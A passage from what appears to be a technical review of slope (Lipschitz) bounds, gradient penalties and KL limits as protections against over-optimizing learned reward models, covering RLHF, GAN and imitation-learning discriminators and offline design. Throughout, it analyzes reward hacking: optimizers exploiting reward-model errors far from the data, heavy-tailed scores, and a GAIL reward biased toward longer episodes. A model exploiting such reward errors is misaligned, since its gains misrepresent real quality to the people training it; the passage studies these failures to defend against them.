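Raising scores while limiting the gradient therefore moves the boundary away from the examples. In their test on two interleaved spirals, gradient penalties generally made this distance two to three times as large. This is a reason to expect more robust classification, including with losses other than the Wasserstein loss. But the boundary runs between the two classes, so a larger distance to it gives little information about scores far outside both.

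### Penalty points far from the data

Designers could also draw penalty points from the whole domain. The table shows each function's average penalties over points spread evenly from −10 to 10, before multiplying by λ or γ/2. All the functions fit the two training examples.

| Function | Highest score | Two-sided | One-sided | Zero-centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 91, at x = 10 | 36.95 | 36.45 | 45.05 |
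| A | 10, at x = 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Straight line y = x | 10, at x = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1, from x = 1 onward | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 |
| C | 1, at x = 1 only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) | 1, from x = 1 onward | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |

All three penalties are now large for D. The one-sided penalty is the same for all the remaining functions. Among these, the two-sided penalty is zero for the straight line, which rises to the edge, and for C, which peaks at the data. It is largest for the function that stays flat on both sides.

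A function that minimizes the training loss plus the zero-centered penalty over the whole domain can't score any point above M, its highest score on the training data. If it did, replacing every score above M with M would leave the training loss unchanged and lower the average squared slope, because the slope becomes zero wherever the cap applies. This argument doesn't work for the other two penalties. Capping doesn't lower the one-sided penalty if the slopes are already at most 1, and it raises the two-sided penalty by creating a flat region.

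This is the most favorable result for any of the three penalties, but it assumes that the penalty points cover the domain and that training finds the minimum. A domain with many dimensions is hard to cover. In the box of 256 by 256 color images, almost all uniformly sampled images lie about 128 from the center, while the corners lie 222 from it. Uniform sampling would therefore almost never place a penalty point near a corner, where a linear score has its maximum.

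A second difficulty is that the penalty has little effect on small slopes, because it squares them. In an earlier example, an unwanted slope of 0.01 moved the maximum to z = 1,000, but that slope adds only 0.0001 to a squared gradient of about 1. The penalty is also the same for slopes of 0.01 and −0.01, so any slope that remains after training can point towards the data or away from them.

Some methods choose penalty points more selectively. For each sample, Terjék searches for the direction in which the critic changes fastest, takes a step of random length in that direction, and compares the critic's scores at the two points. In his CIFAR-10 experiments the steps were between 0.1 and 10 long, while opposite corners of that image space are about 111 apart. GAN training also supplies useful points automatically, because the generated images mark the optimizer's current position. In imitation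 learning, which Blondé and colleagues studied experimentally, the learner's own behavior can supply them. A reward model that designers train once and then freeze has no such points unless the designers add them during training.

### Text and embeddings

Text makes it harder to decide where to measure the gradient. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a small GAN on 32-character pieces of text, with each character represented as a one-hot vector. Their generator passed its probabilities for each character straight to the critic, so the points between real and generated text were valid inputs. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, so two texts that differ in every character are √(32 × 2) = 8 apart. A critic whose slope never exceeds 1 can therefore score them at most 8 points apart. The generated text contained frequent spelling errors, and Gulrajani and colleagues write that it is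 unclear whether the approach scales beyond a toy language model.

A reward model for language usually receives whole tokens and converts each into an embedding, a learned vector. Designers can compute the gradient with respect to these vectors, but it describes tiny movements that no edit to the text can make. Suppose two tokens have the one-dimensional embeddings 0 and 1, and the score is

5·ReLU(x − 0.4) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.6).

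The first token scores 0 and the second scores 1. The gradient is zero at both, so a zero-centered penalty measured there is zero. Replacing each 5 with 500 raises the second token's score to 100 but leaves the penalty at zero.

Applying the gradient penalty at points between the two embeddings would detect the jump. But those points don't correspond to any text, and designers would need a way to align answers of different lengths before interpolating between them. Even then, the points would cover only the space between training answers, and an optimizer can combine familiar tokens into sequences far from any training answer.

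The scale of the embeddings can also weaken the penalty. If the first layer is linear and the embeddings are trainable, doubling every embedding and halving the first layer's weights leaves the score of every text unchanged but halves every gradient with respect to the embeddings. Training can therefore reduce a zero-centered penalty without changing how the network ranks answers. Freezing the embeddings prevents this.

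### Gradients with respect to parameters

Some methods with similar names penalize a different gradient. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) regularizes the gradient of a policy's training objective with respect to the policy's parameters. The paper reproduces an argument that this makes the objective locally Lipschitz "in parameter space", so that it changes little when the weights change slightly. (The section on fixed reward models covers the results of such methods.)

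Penalizing the parameter gradient of a reward model's loss would not limit its slope over inputs either. For f(x) = wx with squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is

2x(wx − y).

With w = 50 and one training example at x = 0.1 with label 5, the fit is exact and the parameter gradient is zero, but the slope over inputs is 50. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of the parameter gradient before each update, does not limit that slope either.

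## When a slope bound does keep the optimum near the data

A slope bound limits how much an optimizer can raise the score by moving a given distance. If the objective subtracts a penalty larger than that limit for each unit of distance from the data, the optimum stays on the data. The designer can therefore use the slope bound to decide how large the penalty must be.

### A cost on distance

Let S be the region that the training data cover, including its boundary, and let dist(x, S) be the distance from x to the nearest point of S. The optimizer maximizes

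r(x) − λ·dist(x, S).

If r has Lipschitz constant L and λ is greater than L, every maximum lies in S. To see why, take any x outside S, at distance d from its nearest point s in S. The Lipschitz inequality gives r(x) ≤ r(s) + Ld, so

r(x) − λd ≤ r(s) − (λ − L)d < r(s).

The distance penalty is zero at s, so s has a higher total than x, and x can't be a maximum. *Metric Regularity. Theory and Applications* (2015) credits the idea to Clarke, who called it an "exact penalty". Clarke's version is local, meaning the penalty only has to exceed the slope near the solution.

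For network A from the earlier sections, with S as the interval from 0 to 1 and a domain from −10 to 10, the total above x = 1 is x − λ(x − 1). With λ = 1.5, it falls from 1 at x = 1 to −3.5 at x = 10, so the maximum is at x = 1. With λ = 0.5, it rises to a maximum of 5.5 at x = 10. Because A is a straight line beyond the data, the optimum jumps from x = 10 to x = 1 as λ rises past 1.

A λ chosen without a slope bound can be far too low. Network D from the previous section equals A on the data but has slope 10 above x = 1. With λ = 1.5, its total at x = 10 is 91 − 13.5 = 77.5, so the maximum stays at the edge. Any λ above 10 would move the maximum back to the data. A designer who can compute dist(x, S) can instead forbid inputs outside S, which works for any reward model and needs no slope bound.

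A squared cost, (λ/2)·dist(x, S)², lets the optimizer leave the data but not go far. At a maximum x, the total must be at least as high as at s, which requires Ld ≥ (λ/2)d² and therefore

d ≤ 2L/λ.

If the domain contains the straight path from x to s, the limit on d halves, from 2L/λ to L/λ. A small step of length t towards s lowers the score by at most Lt and reduces the distance penalty by nearly λdt, so x can be a maximum only if d ≤ L/λ. For network A with λ = 0.5, the total x − 0.25(x − 1)² peaks at x = 3, which is L/λ = 2 from the data. If the domain instead contained only the inputs in S and x = 5, then x = 5 would tie with x = 1 at a total of 1, at a distance of 2L/λ = 4 from the data.

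With this cost, halving the slope halves the limit on distance. So does doubling λ.

### Maximizing the lower envelope

A designer can also maximize the lowest score that the data and the slope bound allow, which is the lower envelope

max_i (y_i − L·‖x − x_i‖).

Each term is at most its label y_i and equals it only at x_i. The envelope therefore has its maximum at the training example with the highest label. In the two-point example with L = 1, this envelope is network C, which peaks at x = 1. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) uses the same formula to compute lower bounds on Q-functions.

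This is a case of what *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls pessimism in the face of uncertainty, which means choosing the option with the highest lower confidence bound rather than the highest estimate. The possible loss then depends on how uncertain the best option is, not on errors about the others. For the envelope, suppose the labels are accurate and the true reward also has slope at most L. Then the best input in the domain can beat the best training example by at most L times that input's distance from the data, which is 9 in the two-point example.

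The method is safe, but it returns an input the designer already had. It does more when part of the input is fixed, as the prompt is in RLHF. Suppose an input consists of a situation and an action, and the training data contain situation 0 with actions 0 and 1, labelled 0 and 1. In a new situation, 0.5, no training input is available. With L = 1 the envelope is highest at action 1, where it equals 0.5, and it is about −8 at action 10. The optimizer copies the best known action from the nearest situation. (Methods that instead train a network to score low away from the data come up in the section on fixed reward models.)

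### From single outputs to policies

A policy produces a distribution of outputs, so the corresponding question is how much its average reward can exceed that of the reference policy π_ref. Pair each output Y of the trained policy π with an output Y′ of the reference. In every pair, r(Y) − r(Y′) is at most L·‖Y − Y′‖. Averaging over the pairs, and choosing the pairing with the smallest average distance, gives

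E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ L·W(π, π_ref),

where W is the Wasserstein distance from the previous section. *Empirical distribution of good channel codes with non-vanishing error probability (extended version)* (2013) uses this argument for Lipschitz functions in general. It also carries the exact penalty over to policies. If the designer subtracts λW from the average reward with λ greater than L, the best policy is the reference itself, unchanged.

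RLHF usually penalizes KL divergence, which contains no notion of distance between outputs. The connection is a *transport inequality*, a property that some reference distributions have and others lack. It holds if there is a constant σ such that, for every policy π,

W(π, π_ref) ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)).

Together, the two inequalities give

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ L·σ·√(2·KL).

With L = σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 10 nats, the limit is √20 ≈ 4.47. A shifted normal distribution reaches it. Let the reference be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for which σ = 1. Moving the mean to m costs m²/2 nats, so 10 nats pay for a shift of 4.47, and the reward r(x) = x rises by exactly that much. (Network A gains 4.07 from the same shift, because its average under the reference is already 0.40.)

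Ten nats is therefore a substantial distance. The shifted policy produces a value above 4.47 half the time, compared with about four times in a million for the reference.

Raginsky and Sason (2015), in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications*, present a theorem by Bobkov and Götze on which references qualify. The transport inequality holds with constant σ exactly when every function with Lipschitz constant 1 is *sub-Gaussian* under the reference, meaning that

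log E[exp(t·(f − E[f]))] ≤ σ²t²/2 for every t.

Roughly, the values of f have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The standard normal distribution has σ = 1 in any number of dimensions. For other sub-Gaussian distributions in k dimensions, *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (2019) guarantees only a σ² proportional to k, so the limit on the gain grows with √k.

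Every reference distribution on a bounded domain also qualifies. If no two inputs are more than D apart, a function with slope at most 1 varies by at most D, so Hoeffding's lemma allows σ = D/2. This guarantee is weak because the gain can never exceed LD, and the bound is larger than LD once the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats.

For text, the bound can be sharper if distance is the number of positions at which two texts differ. When the reference draws n tokens independently, Raginsky and Sason's results give W ≤ √(n·KL/2). With a KL of 10 nats and 100 tokens, W is at most 22.4 changed tokens on average. If replacing one token never changes the score by more than 0.1, the average reward can rise by at most 2.24, compared with 10 if the policy could replace every token. Language models don't draw tokens independently, so this limit isn't guaranteed to hold for a chatbot.

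### Heavy and light tails

The KL limit needs a slope bound only to control how the scores are distributed under the reference. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) states that if the scores are sub-Gaussian under the reference with constant s, the gain is at most s·√(2·KL) for any algorithm. A slope bound L and a transport inequality with constant σ together ensure s = Lσ.

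The same limit applies to best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one. Under mild conditions, its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 100, this bound is 3.6 nats, so the gain is at most 2.69 when s = 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the actual gain is about 2.51.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Scores are heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential. The construction raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t and leaves the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Making these scores somewhat more common adds little KL divergence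 because they are not extremely rare under the reference.

Their example is a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, and a policy that produces scores above t with probability 1/t^0.8. For t = 10,000, the average reward is about 9.5 and the KL divergence is 0.012 nats. For t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises to about 24 while the KL divergence falls to 0.0005 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with the same variance, a KL divergence of 0.012 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.27. If the scores are heavy-tailed because of error in the reward model, while the true reward has light tails, such a policy does no better than the reference policy on the true reward.

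A slope bound rules out this failure whenever the reference satisfies a transport inequality. This requires no explicit penalty, because every ReLU network already has some finite L. Under a normal reference, the network's scores have light tails even without weight normalization, and spectral normalization only makes the constant s smaller. The final normalization layers covered earlier bound a transformer's scores, so they also strictly rule out heavy tails. In practice, the size of the constant still matters. Kwa and colleagues treat scores as effectively heavy-tailed if they reach large enough values and follow a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they can take.

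Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. Starling's results on 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 7B-chat and gain only about 0.02 points. These results suggest light tails, but samples of this size contain few events rarer than one in 10,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

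Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward both have light tails, are independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is essential. In a counterexample they give, the true reward V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the true reward of the selected outputs never gets far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. With normal errors it should be 1, which leaves their point intact.)

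They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues found over-optimization in language models even though the tails seem light. A slope bound has no obvious effect on this dependence.

### Reward scale and the KL coefficient

In RLHF, slope and KL penalty strength turn out to be partly the same setting. The policy that maximizes E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

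where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this in a few lines. Substituting the formula into the definition of KL divergence gives, for any policy π,

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. The proof requires the average of exp(r/β) under the reference to be finite. A slope bound and a transport inequality together ensure this for every β.

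π* depends on the reward only through r/β, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. With a standard normal reference and the reward Lx, for example, π* is a normal distribution with mean L/β. For L = 1 and β = 0.25, the mean is 4 and the KL divergence is 8 nats. Either halving L or doubling β lowers the mean to 2 and the divergence to 2 nats.

The general limit has the same form. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference, so β·KL can't exceed the gain in reward, which is at most Lσ·√(2·KL). Solving for the divergence gives

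KL ≤ 2(Lσ/β)².

However, many developers adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues note. Rescaling the reward then changes nothing, because β changes in proportion.

A slope bound makes a difference only if it changes the reward's shape, as it does for networks A and D. Suppose the possible outputs are 0, 1 and 10, and the reference policy almost always produces 0 or 1. A and D give the same scores at 0 and 1, but D's slope of 10 beyond the data makes its score at 10 far higher than A's.

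| Policy | Output 0 | Output 1 | Output 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.995% | 49.995% | 0.01% |
| Best for A, β = 2 | 37% | 62% | 1.1% |
| Best for D, β = 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Best for D, β = 19.2 | 48% | 51% | 1.1% |

With D, raising β enough to suppress the distant output also removes most of the preference for 1 over 0, even though the training data support that preference. No value of β with D produces the same policy as A at β = 2. A slope bound of 1 excludes D, so in this example it lets the policy learn more from the data at the same risk.

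A slope bound doesn't rule out small unwanted slopes, such as the term 0.01z in an earlier example, but the KL penalty alone limits the effect of that term. If z is standard normal under the reference, the term shifts the mean of z by only 0.01/β, or 0.1 for β = 0.1.

### What a guarantee on the true reward needs

These limits apply only to the reward model's own score. Bounding the true reward r* requires assumptions about r* as well. If r* has slope at most L*, then by the pairing argument its average can fall at most L*·W below the reference's. With L* = σ = 1 and a KL divergence of 10 nats, the average true reward could still drop by 4.47.

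Slope bounds on both functions can't certify an improvement. The difference r − r* has slope at most L + L*, so

true gain ≥ reward model's gain − (L + L*)·W.

The reward model's gain is itself at most L·W, so the right-hand side is never positive.

Guaranteeing that the true reward improves requires an accurate reward model. If the model is within ε of the true reward on every output, the true gain is within 2ε of the predicted gain. Mroueh proves a related result for best-of-n, but reward models lack such error bounds beyond their training data. A distance penalty with λ above L relaxes the condition because it puts the optimum in S. The error then has to be at most ε only in S, and the chosen output's true reward is within 2ε of the best in S.

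Limiting the reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward, profit, has heavy tails. Clipping its reward to a fixed range would remove any incentive to consider very large gains or losses.

The distance has to reflect the differences that matter to the true reward. KL divergence ignores how similar outputs are. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a photo of a small cat. If the reference policy answers "cat", other measures in the same family as KL place a policy that answers "kitten" as far away as one that answers "table". Na and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an approximate Wasserstein distance between next-token distributions, which is smaller when tokens have similar meanings. This penalty achieved higher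 win rates than KL on dialogue with Gemma-2B, a small language model. They also tried estimating the distance with a critic network, as Wasserstein GANs do, but found that it restrained the policy too little.

Answers with similar meanings can still differ in value, though. Adding "not" to a sentence of medical advice can turn a good answer into a dangerous one. If two such answers are 0.1 apart and their true rewards differ by 5, L* is at least 50. At 10 nats with σ = 1, the bound on the loss of true reward is then at least 224 points.

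## Discriminators used as rewards in GANs and imitation learning

Much of the experimental evidence for slope limits comes from discriminators whose scores serve as a reward, either for an image generator or for an agent that imitates an expert. In some of these experiments, the agent learned nothing without a slope limit and nearly matched the expert with one. But the discriminators kept training on the generator's or agent's latest outputs, which can correct scores that are wrongly high, while a reward model that is trained once and then frozen gets no such correction.

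### Why GANs needed a limit on slope

In the original GAN, the discriminator outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that an image x is real. The generator learns by lowering the average of log(1 − D(x)) over its own images. If the discriminator separates the two groups too well, the generator has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a generated sample is at 0, a real one is at 1, and the discriminator is

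D(x) = σ(k(x − 0.5)).

As the generated sample moves towards the real one, the generator's loss falls at a rate of k·D(x). At x = 0 this rate is 0.54 for k = 2 but only 0.0009 for k = 20. The discriminator with k = 20 is more accurate, but it gives the generator a signal about 600 times weaker. Gulrajani and colleagues note that developers can instead train the generator to raise log D(x), which helps but can still go wrong when the discriminator is good.

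With an ideal discriminator, the original GAN minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If all the real samples are at 0 and all the generated ones are at θ, this divergence has the same value for every θ except 0. The Wasserstein distance, by contrast, is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the generator improves. The slope limit makes the critic's score gap measure this distance and gives the generator a usable gradient even when the two groups are far apart. Neither requires the critic to give its highest score to a real image.

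Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small images, once as a standard GAN and once with the Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score exceeded 5. Of the 200 architectures, 147 succeeded only with the Wasserstein loss and penalty, 42 succeeded both ways, 11 failed both ways, and none succeeded only as a standard GAN. This is strong evidence that the combination makes training more reliable, but the Inception score evaluates the generator's images, not the critic's maximum.

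### What the optimal critic leaves open

According to the theorem behind the two-sided penalty, an optimal critic has a slope of 1 along the line from each generated sample to its real partner, when samples are paired to minimize the average distance between partners. Gulrajani and colleagues also prove that, wherever the critic is differentiable on that line, its gradient points straight at the real partner, so a generated sample that follows the gradient moves directly towards that partner.

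Outside these lines, the critic only has to respect the slope limit. If a generated sample is at 0 and a real one is at 1, a slope limit of 1 means their scores can differ by at most 1. Networks A, B and C from the earlier sections all reach this maximum, so all three are optimal critics under the Wasserstein objective, even though their scores at x = 10 are 10, 1 and −8 respectively.

Gulrajani and colleagues write that penalizing the discriminator's slope only between real and generated samples "seems sufficient". This is probably true for a generator whose outputs have to move from the generated samples to the real ones. But an optimizer that continues past the real samples enters a region where the penalty has no direct effect.

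If the generator matches the real data exactly, every possible critic gives real and generated images the same average score. The objective is then zero for every critic, so it no longer determines a fully trained critic's scores, even on the real data.

### Imitation learning with a learned reward

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) applies the GAN method to behavior. An expert demonstrates a task, and a discriminator learns to tell the expert's states and actions from the agent's. The agent uses reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the discriminator. Unlike a GAN generator, the agent usually receives only the score, not the gradient.

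Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied off-policy adversarial imitation learning, in which the agent also learns from stored records of its past behavior. They trained robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, using at most 10 demonstrations of about 1,000 steps each. They kept only every 20th step, so the discriminator had at most about 500 expert examples. Each experiment used five base random seeds, with 16 parallel workers per seed.

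Without a gradient penalty, the agents earned almost no reward. Spectral normalization alone helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the label 1 for expert examples with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agents still performed far worse than the expert. With a gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's return, the total reward per episode under the task's own reward function. The improvement was large on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum.

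The penalty was not needed to reach peak performance in the on-policy version, where the agent learns only from its current behavior. Agents without the penalty reached peak performance sooner on two of the five tasks, but the penalty sped up learning on the other three, including Humanoid, the hardest.

Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to narrow peaks in the reward. An overfitted discriminator scores expert examples high and nearby inputs low. The off-policy agent trains its Q-function partly on the Q-function's own estimates for the next step, so the peaks carry over into the Q-function and then into the policy. The on-policy agent averages rewards over longer stretches of behavior, which smooths out the peaks.

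This problem differs from having a reward maximum far from the data. On this account, the highest rewards are correctly located at the expert examples, but the reward around them changes too sharply for the agent to optimize. Blondé and colleagues take the location of the maxima as given and argue for the penalty because it flattens the reward around them.

They also derive a limit on the slope of the Q-function. Suppose the reward has slope at most δ, and each later reward counts γ times as much as the one before. Let C measure how strongly the next state and action respond to the current ones. The stated limit on the Q-function's slope is then

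δ / √(1 − γ²C), provided that γ²C is below 1.

With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, this bound on the Q-function's slope is 7.1δ, which is too low. Suppose the agent always takes the same action, the state s never changes, and the reward is δs. Then C = 1 and the Q-function is δs/(1 − γ), which has slope 100δ. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the gradients point the same way. A weaker bound still holds when C is small enough, so a smooth reward can guarantee a smooth Q-function.

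### Where the penalty worked best

Blondé and colleagues compared three places to measure the gradient: on the lines between agent and expert samples, around the expert samples, and around the agent's samples. In the last two cases they added random noise with variance 10 to each sample, which is large given that the simulator's observations are clipped to between −5 and 5.

All three versions closed much of the gap to the expert on most tasks. Measuring the gradient between the agent's and the expert's samples generally gave the highest return and the steadiest training. The other two versions became unstable late in training on some tasks. Blondé and colleagues suggest that a penalty between the samples makes rewards rise gradually towards the expert. As the agent improves, the penalty points concentrate in the shrinking space between agent and expert. Noise of fixed size keeps placing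 points in regions that the agent will never visit again.

The result is therefore a poor guide to where a frozen reward model needs a penalty, because optimization against that model might still reach those distant regions.

Two other variations bear on whether the result supports bounding the slope itself. A one-sided penalty performed about as well as the two-sided form, so limiting the slope was enough without holding it at 1. A target slope of 0 worked poorly unless the penalty had a very small weight.

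### Other regularizers work too

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested whether gradient penalties were essential. They trained more than 500,000 agents on 10 tasks, five with simulated walking robots and five with a simulated hand that opened doors, hammered nails or turned a pen. Two of the hand tasks used human demonstrations, and the others used demonstrations by trained agents. They varied dozens of settings at random and compared seven ways to regularize the discriminator.

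Orsini and colleagues mainly measured the 95th percentile of performance for each choice, which estimates what a developer could expect after trying about 13 random configurations of the other settings. Spectral normalization performed best overall. Gradient penalties, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, were only slightly worse and about equal to one another. The order stayed the same when they chose the best settings for each regularizer.

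The best weight decay coefficient was 10, which is 100 times the largest value in the earlier table of language reward models. Weight decay's success here is therefore no evidence that the smaller values used for language models have a similar effect.

Regularization mattered mainly on the harder tasks and with human demonstrations. After tuning, agents did very well without any explicit regularizer on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the same four tasks on which Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty necessary.

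The studies probably differ mainly in tuning. Orsini and colleagues point out that Blondé and colleagues used a single configuration of the other settings. In the larger study, discriminators without regularization did best at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the agent. Training this slowly also keeps a discriminator from separating the samples too sharply. Without such slow training, a gradient penalty can be essential. The difference in settings might also explain why spectral normalization barely helped in one study and performed best in the other, although neither study tested this directly.

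A later version of the paper by Blondé and colleagues replies that weight decay and dropout also encourage a lower Lipschitz constant, though less directly. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the good results obtained without any explicit regularizer. Together, the studies support the weaker claim that adversarial imitation needs some restraint on the discriminator, and that limiting its slope is one reliable way to do this.

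Both studies measured return with the task's own reward function, which is a better test than the discriminator's score. However, a high return doesn't show that the discriminator scores highest on expert behavior. The usual GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so an agent collects more reward by prolonging the episode. On tasks where falling over ends the episode, surviving longer also raises the task return. When this bias toward longer episodes wasn't corrected, that reward performed much better than the alternatives on such tasks. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning came from the bias, more than from imitating the expert.

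### What retraining corrects

A small example separates the effect of retraining from the effect of the slope limit. The real data is at 1 and the generator starts at 0. The generator follows the sign of the critic's gradient in steps of 0.3, and the first critic is network A. After four steps the generator is at 1.2, past the real data.

If training now updates the critic, the generated sample at 1.2 has to score below the real one at 1. The best critic with slope at most 1 therefore falls between them, and the generator moves back to 0.9. With continued retraining it alternates between 0.9 and 1.2. If A stays frozen, the generator keeps going and reaches x = 10 after 34 steps. Both critics have slope at most 1, so the slope limit doesn't explain the different outcomes. (A frozen B would stop the generator at 1.2, and a frozen C would send it back.)

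A discriminator is easy to retrain because every output of the generator or agent is automatically labeled "not real" or "not expert". These labels also penalize any departure from the data, including an improvement. Retraining a chatbot reward model on unfamiliar answers, however, requires new judgments of whether those answers are good or bad.

The correction is also limited to regions the optimizer has visited, because other regions get no negative labels. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators did best when trained on as much of the agent's past behavior as possible, perhaps partly because regions the agent explored earlier then keep their negative labels.

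The reward can also become steeper once the discriminator stops training. Blondé and colleagues penalize the gradient of the discriminator D, but the agent receives −log(1 − D) as its reward. If D has slope at most k, the reward's slope is at most k/(1 − D), which is 2k at D = 0.5 and 100k at D = 0.99. They argue that the reward stays smooth in practice because D starts near 0 on the agent's samples and ideally settles around 0.5. This holds only while the discriminator keeps adapting. If it is frozen, an optimizer can push D towards 1, where the bound on the reward's slope grows without limit.

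### Optimizing a frozen score

*Adversarial symmetric GANs* (2019) explains why freezing a discriminator can be dangerous. The gradient that guides a GAN's generator is the same one an attacker would use to make adversarial samples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Ordinary GANs still produce meaningful images partly because the discriminator trains on a wide variety of fakes, but its gradient is still very noisy. Also training the discriminator on adversarial versions of real images improved FID, a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, by 10 to 50%.

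*Paint by Word* (2021) describes an experiment in which the scorer was CLIP, a fixed network that rates how well an image matches a text. When the experimenters used the Adam optimizer to search for a high-scoring image among the outputs of a StyleGAN2 generator trained on bird photos, the result didn't look like a photo of a bird. An evolutionary method, which looks for a region of good images instead of a single best one, produced more realistic images that matched the text well, though it may not reach equally good scores. CLIP isn't a discriminator, and because the experiment used only one scorer, it doesn't show whether a slope limit would have helped.

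The difference between sampling and maximizing also affects a comparison the researcher Katja Grace made in 2022. She cited convincing AI-generated faces as a sign that machine learning can capture something complicated without leaving out an essential part. Those faces are samples from a generator that learned to produce images resembling photographs. Their quality is good evidence that a network can learn what faces look like, but not that the image with the highest face score from a fixed network would be a face. In *Paint by Word*, even a generator of realistic birds produced an unrealistic image when an optimizer chose its input to maximize a fixed score.

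A frozen reward can also fail without leading the optimizer to strange inputs. Blondé and colleagues tested random expert distillation, which uses expert examples to learn a reward based on how familiar a state and action are, then keeps that reward fixed. On every task, agents trained with it stopped improving while their performance was still well below the expert's. They stayed upright until time ran out but did not get better at moving. Blondé and colleagues explain that once an agent is similar enough to the expert, all its rewards are nearly the same. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the reward, because this reward is not a discriminator and had no gradient penalty.

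More encouraging evidence comes from robots that plan with a learned reward. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025) trains a discriminator against a planner that simulates many action sequences and favors those with the highest predicted reward. After training, the planner keeps using the discriminator's score, together with a learned estimate of later rewards.

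In a driving simulation, the four expert trajectories ran from near the origin to a goal 10 meters away along each axis. Han and colleagues started vehicles at random positions in a 40-by-40-meter square. The planner reached the goal from significantly more of these positions than a GAIL policy did. The planner looked at most 3 meters ahead, so it had to rely on the learned scores across areas far from any demonstration.

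This result shows that a learned reward can guide a planner back towards the data from well outside it. However, the planner searched only states the vehicle could physically reach within 100 time steps, starting from its previous plan, rather than searching the whole domain for the highest score. The implementation includes spectral normalization, but the experiment compared a planner with a policy, so it doesn't show how much the normalization contributed.

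A test compared different uses of the reward on a small real car that had to follow a track after a single demonstration. The GAIL policy strayed from the track by 0.56 meters on average over its best five laps. A planner that used the reward and value estimates from GAIL training strayed by 0.37 meters, after some hand tuning. When the planner was also used in training, the error fell to 0.17 meters. This system also used a different reward formula, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to training the discriminator against the optimizer that would later use it.

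## Tests on fixed reward models for designs, images and text

In offline design optimization, researchers train a reward model on a fixed set of past designs and their measured results, such as proteins and their fluorescence, and don't update it afterward. They improve designs by gradient ascent on the model's score, then evaluate them with the true objective. These evaluations show whether smoothing the reward model leads to better designs. Similar experiments exist for image generators, but the experiments on language models constrain something other than the reward model's slope.

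### Flattening the model or lowering its scores

Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *RoMA*, try to make the model less steep. During training, their method adds random noise to the inputs and fits a model that stays accurate even under the worst small change to its weights. During the search, it adjusts the weights before every ascent step to minimize

‖∇f(x)‖ + α·(f(x) − f_prev(x))²,

where x is the current design and f_prev is the model from the previous step. The gradient term flattens the model at x, and the other term keeps the score there from changing much. No layer may move by more than 0.5% of its size, or 0.05% on some tasks. This is a gradient penalty at the optimizer's current position, however far that is from the data.

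*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* describes a method, COMs for short, that acts on the scores instead. During training, it takes designs from the data, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model, and adds the following term to the squared error:

α × (average score where the ascents end − average score on the data).

Minimizing this term lowers the scores that ascent finds and raises the scores of real designs.

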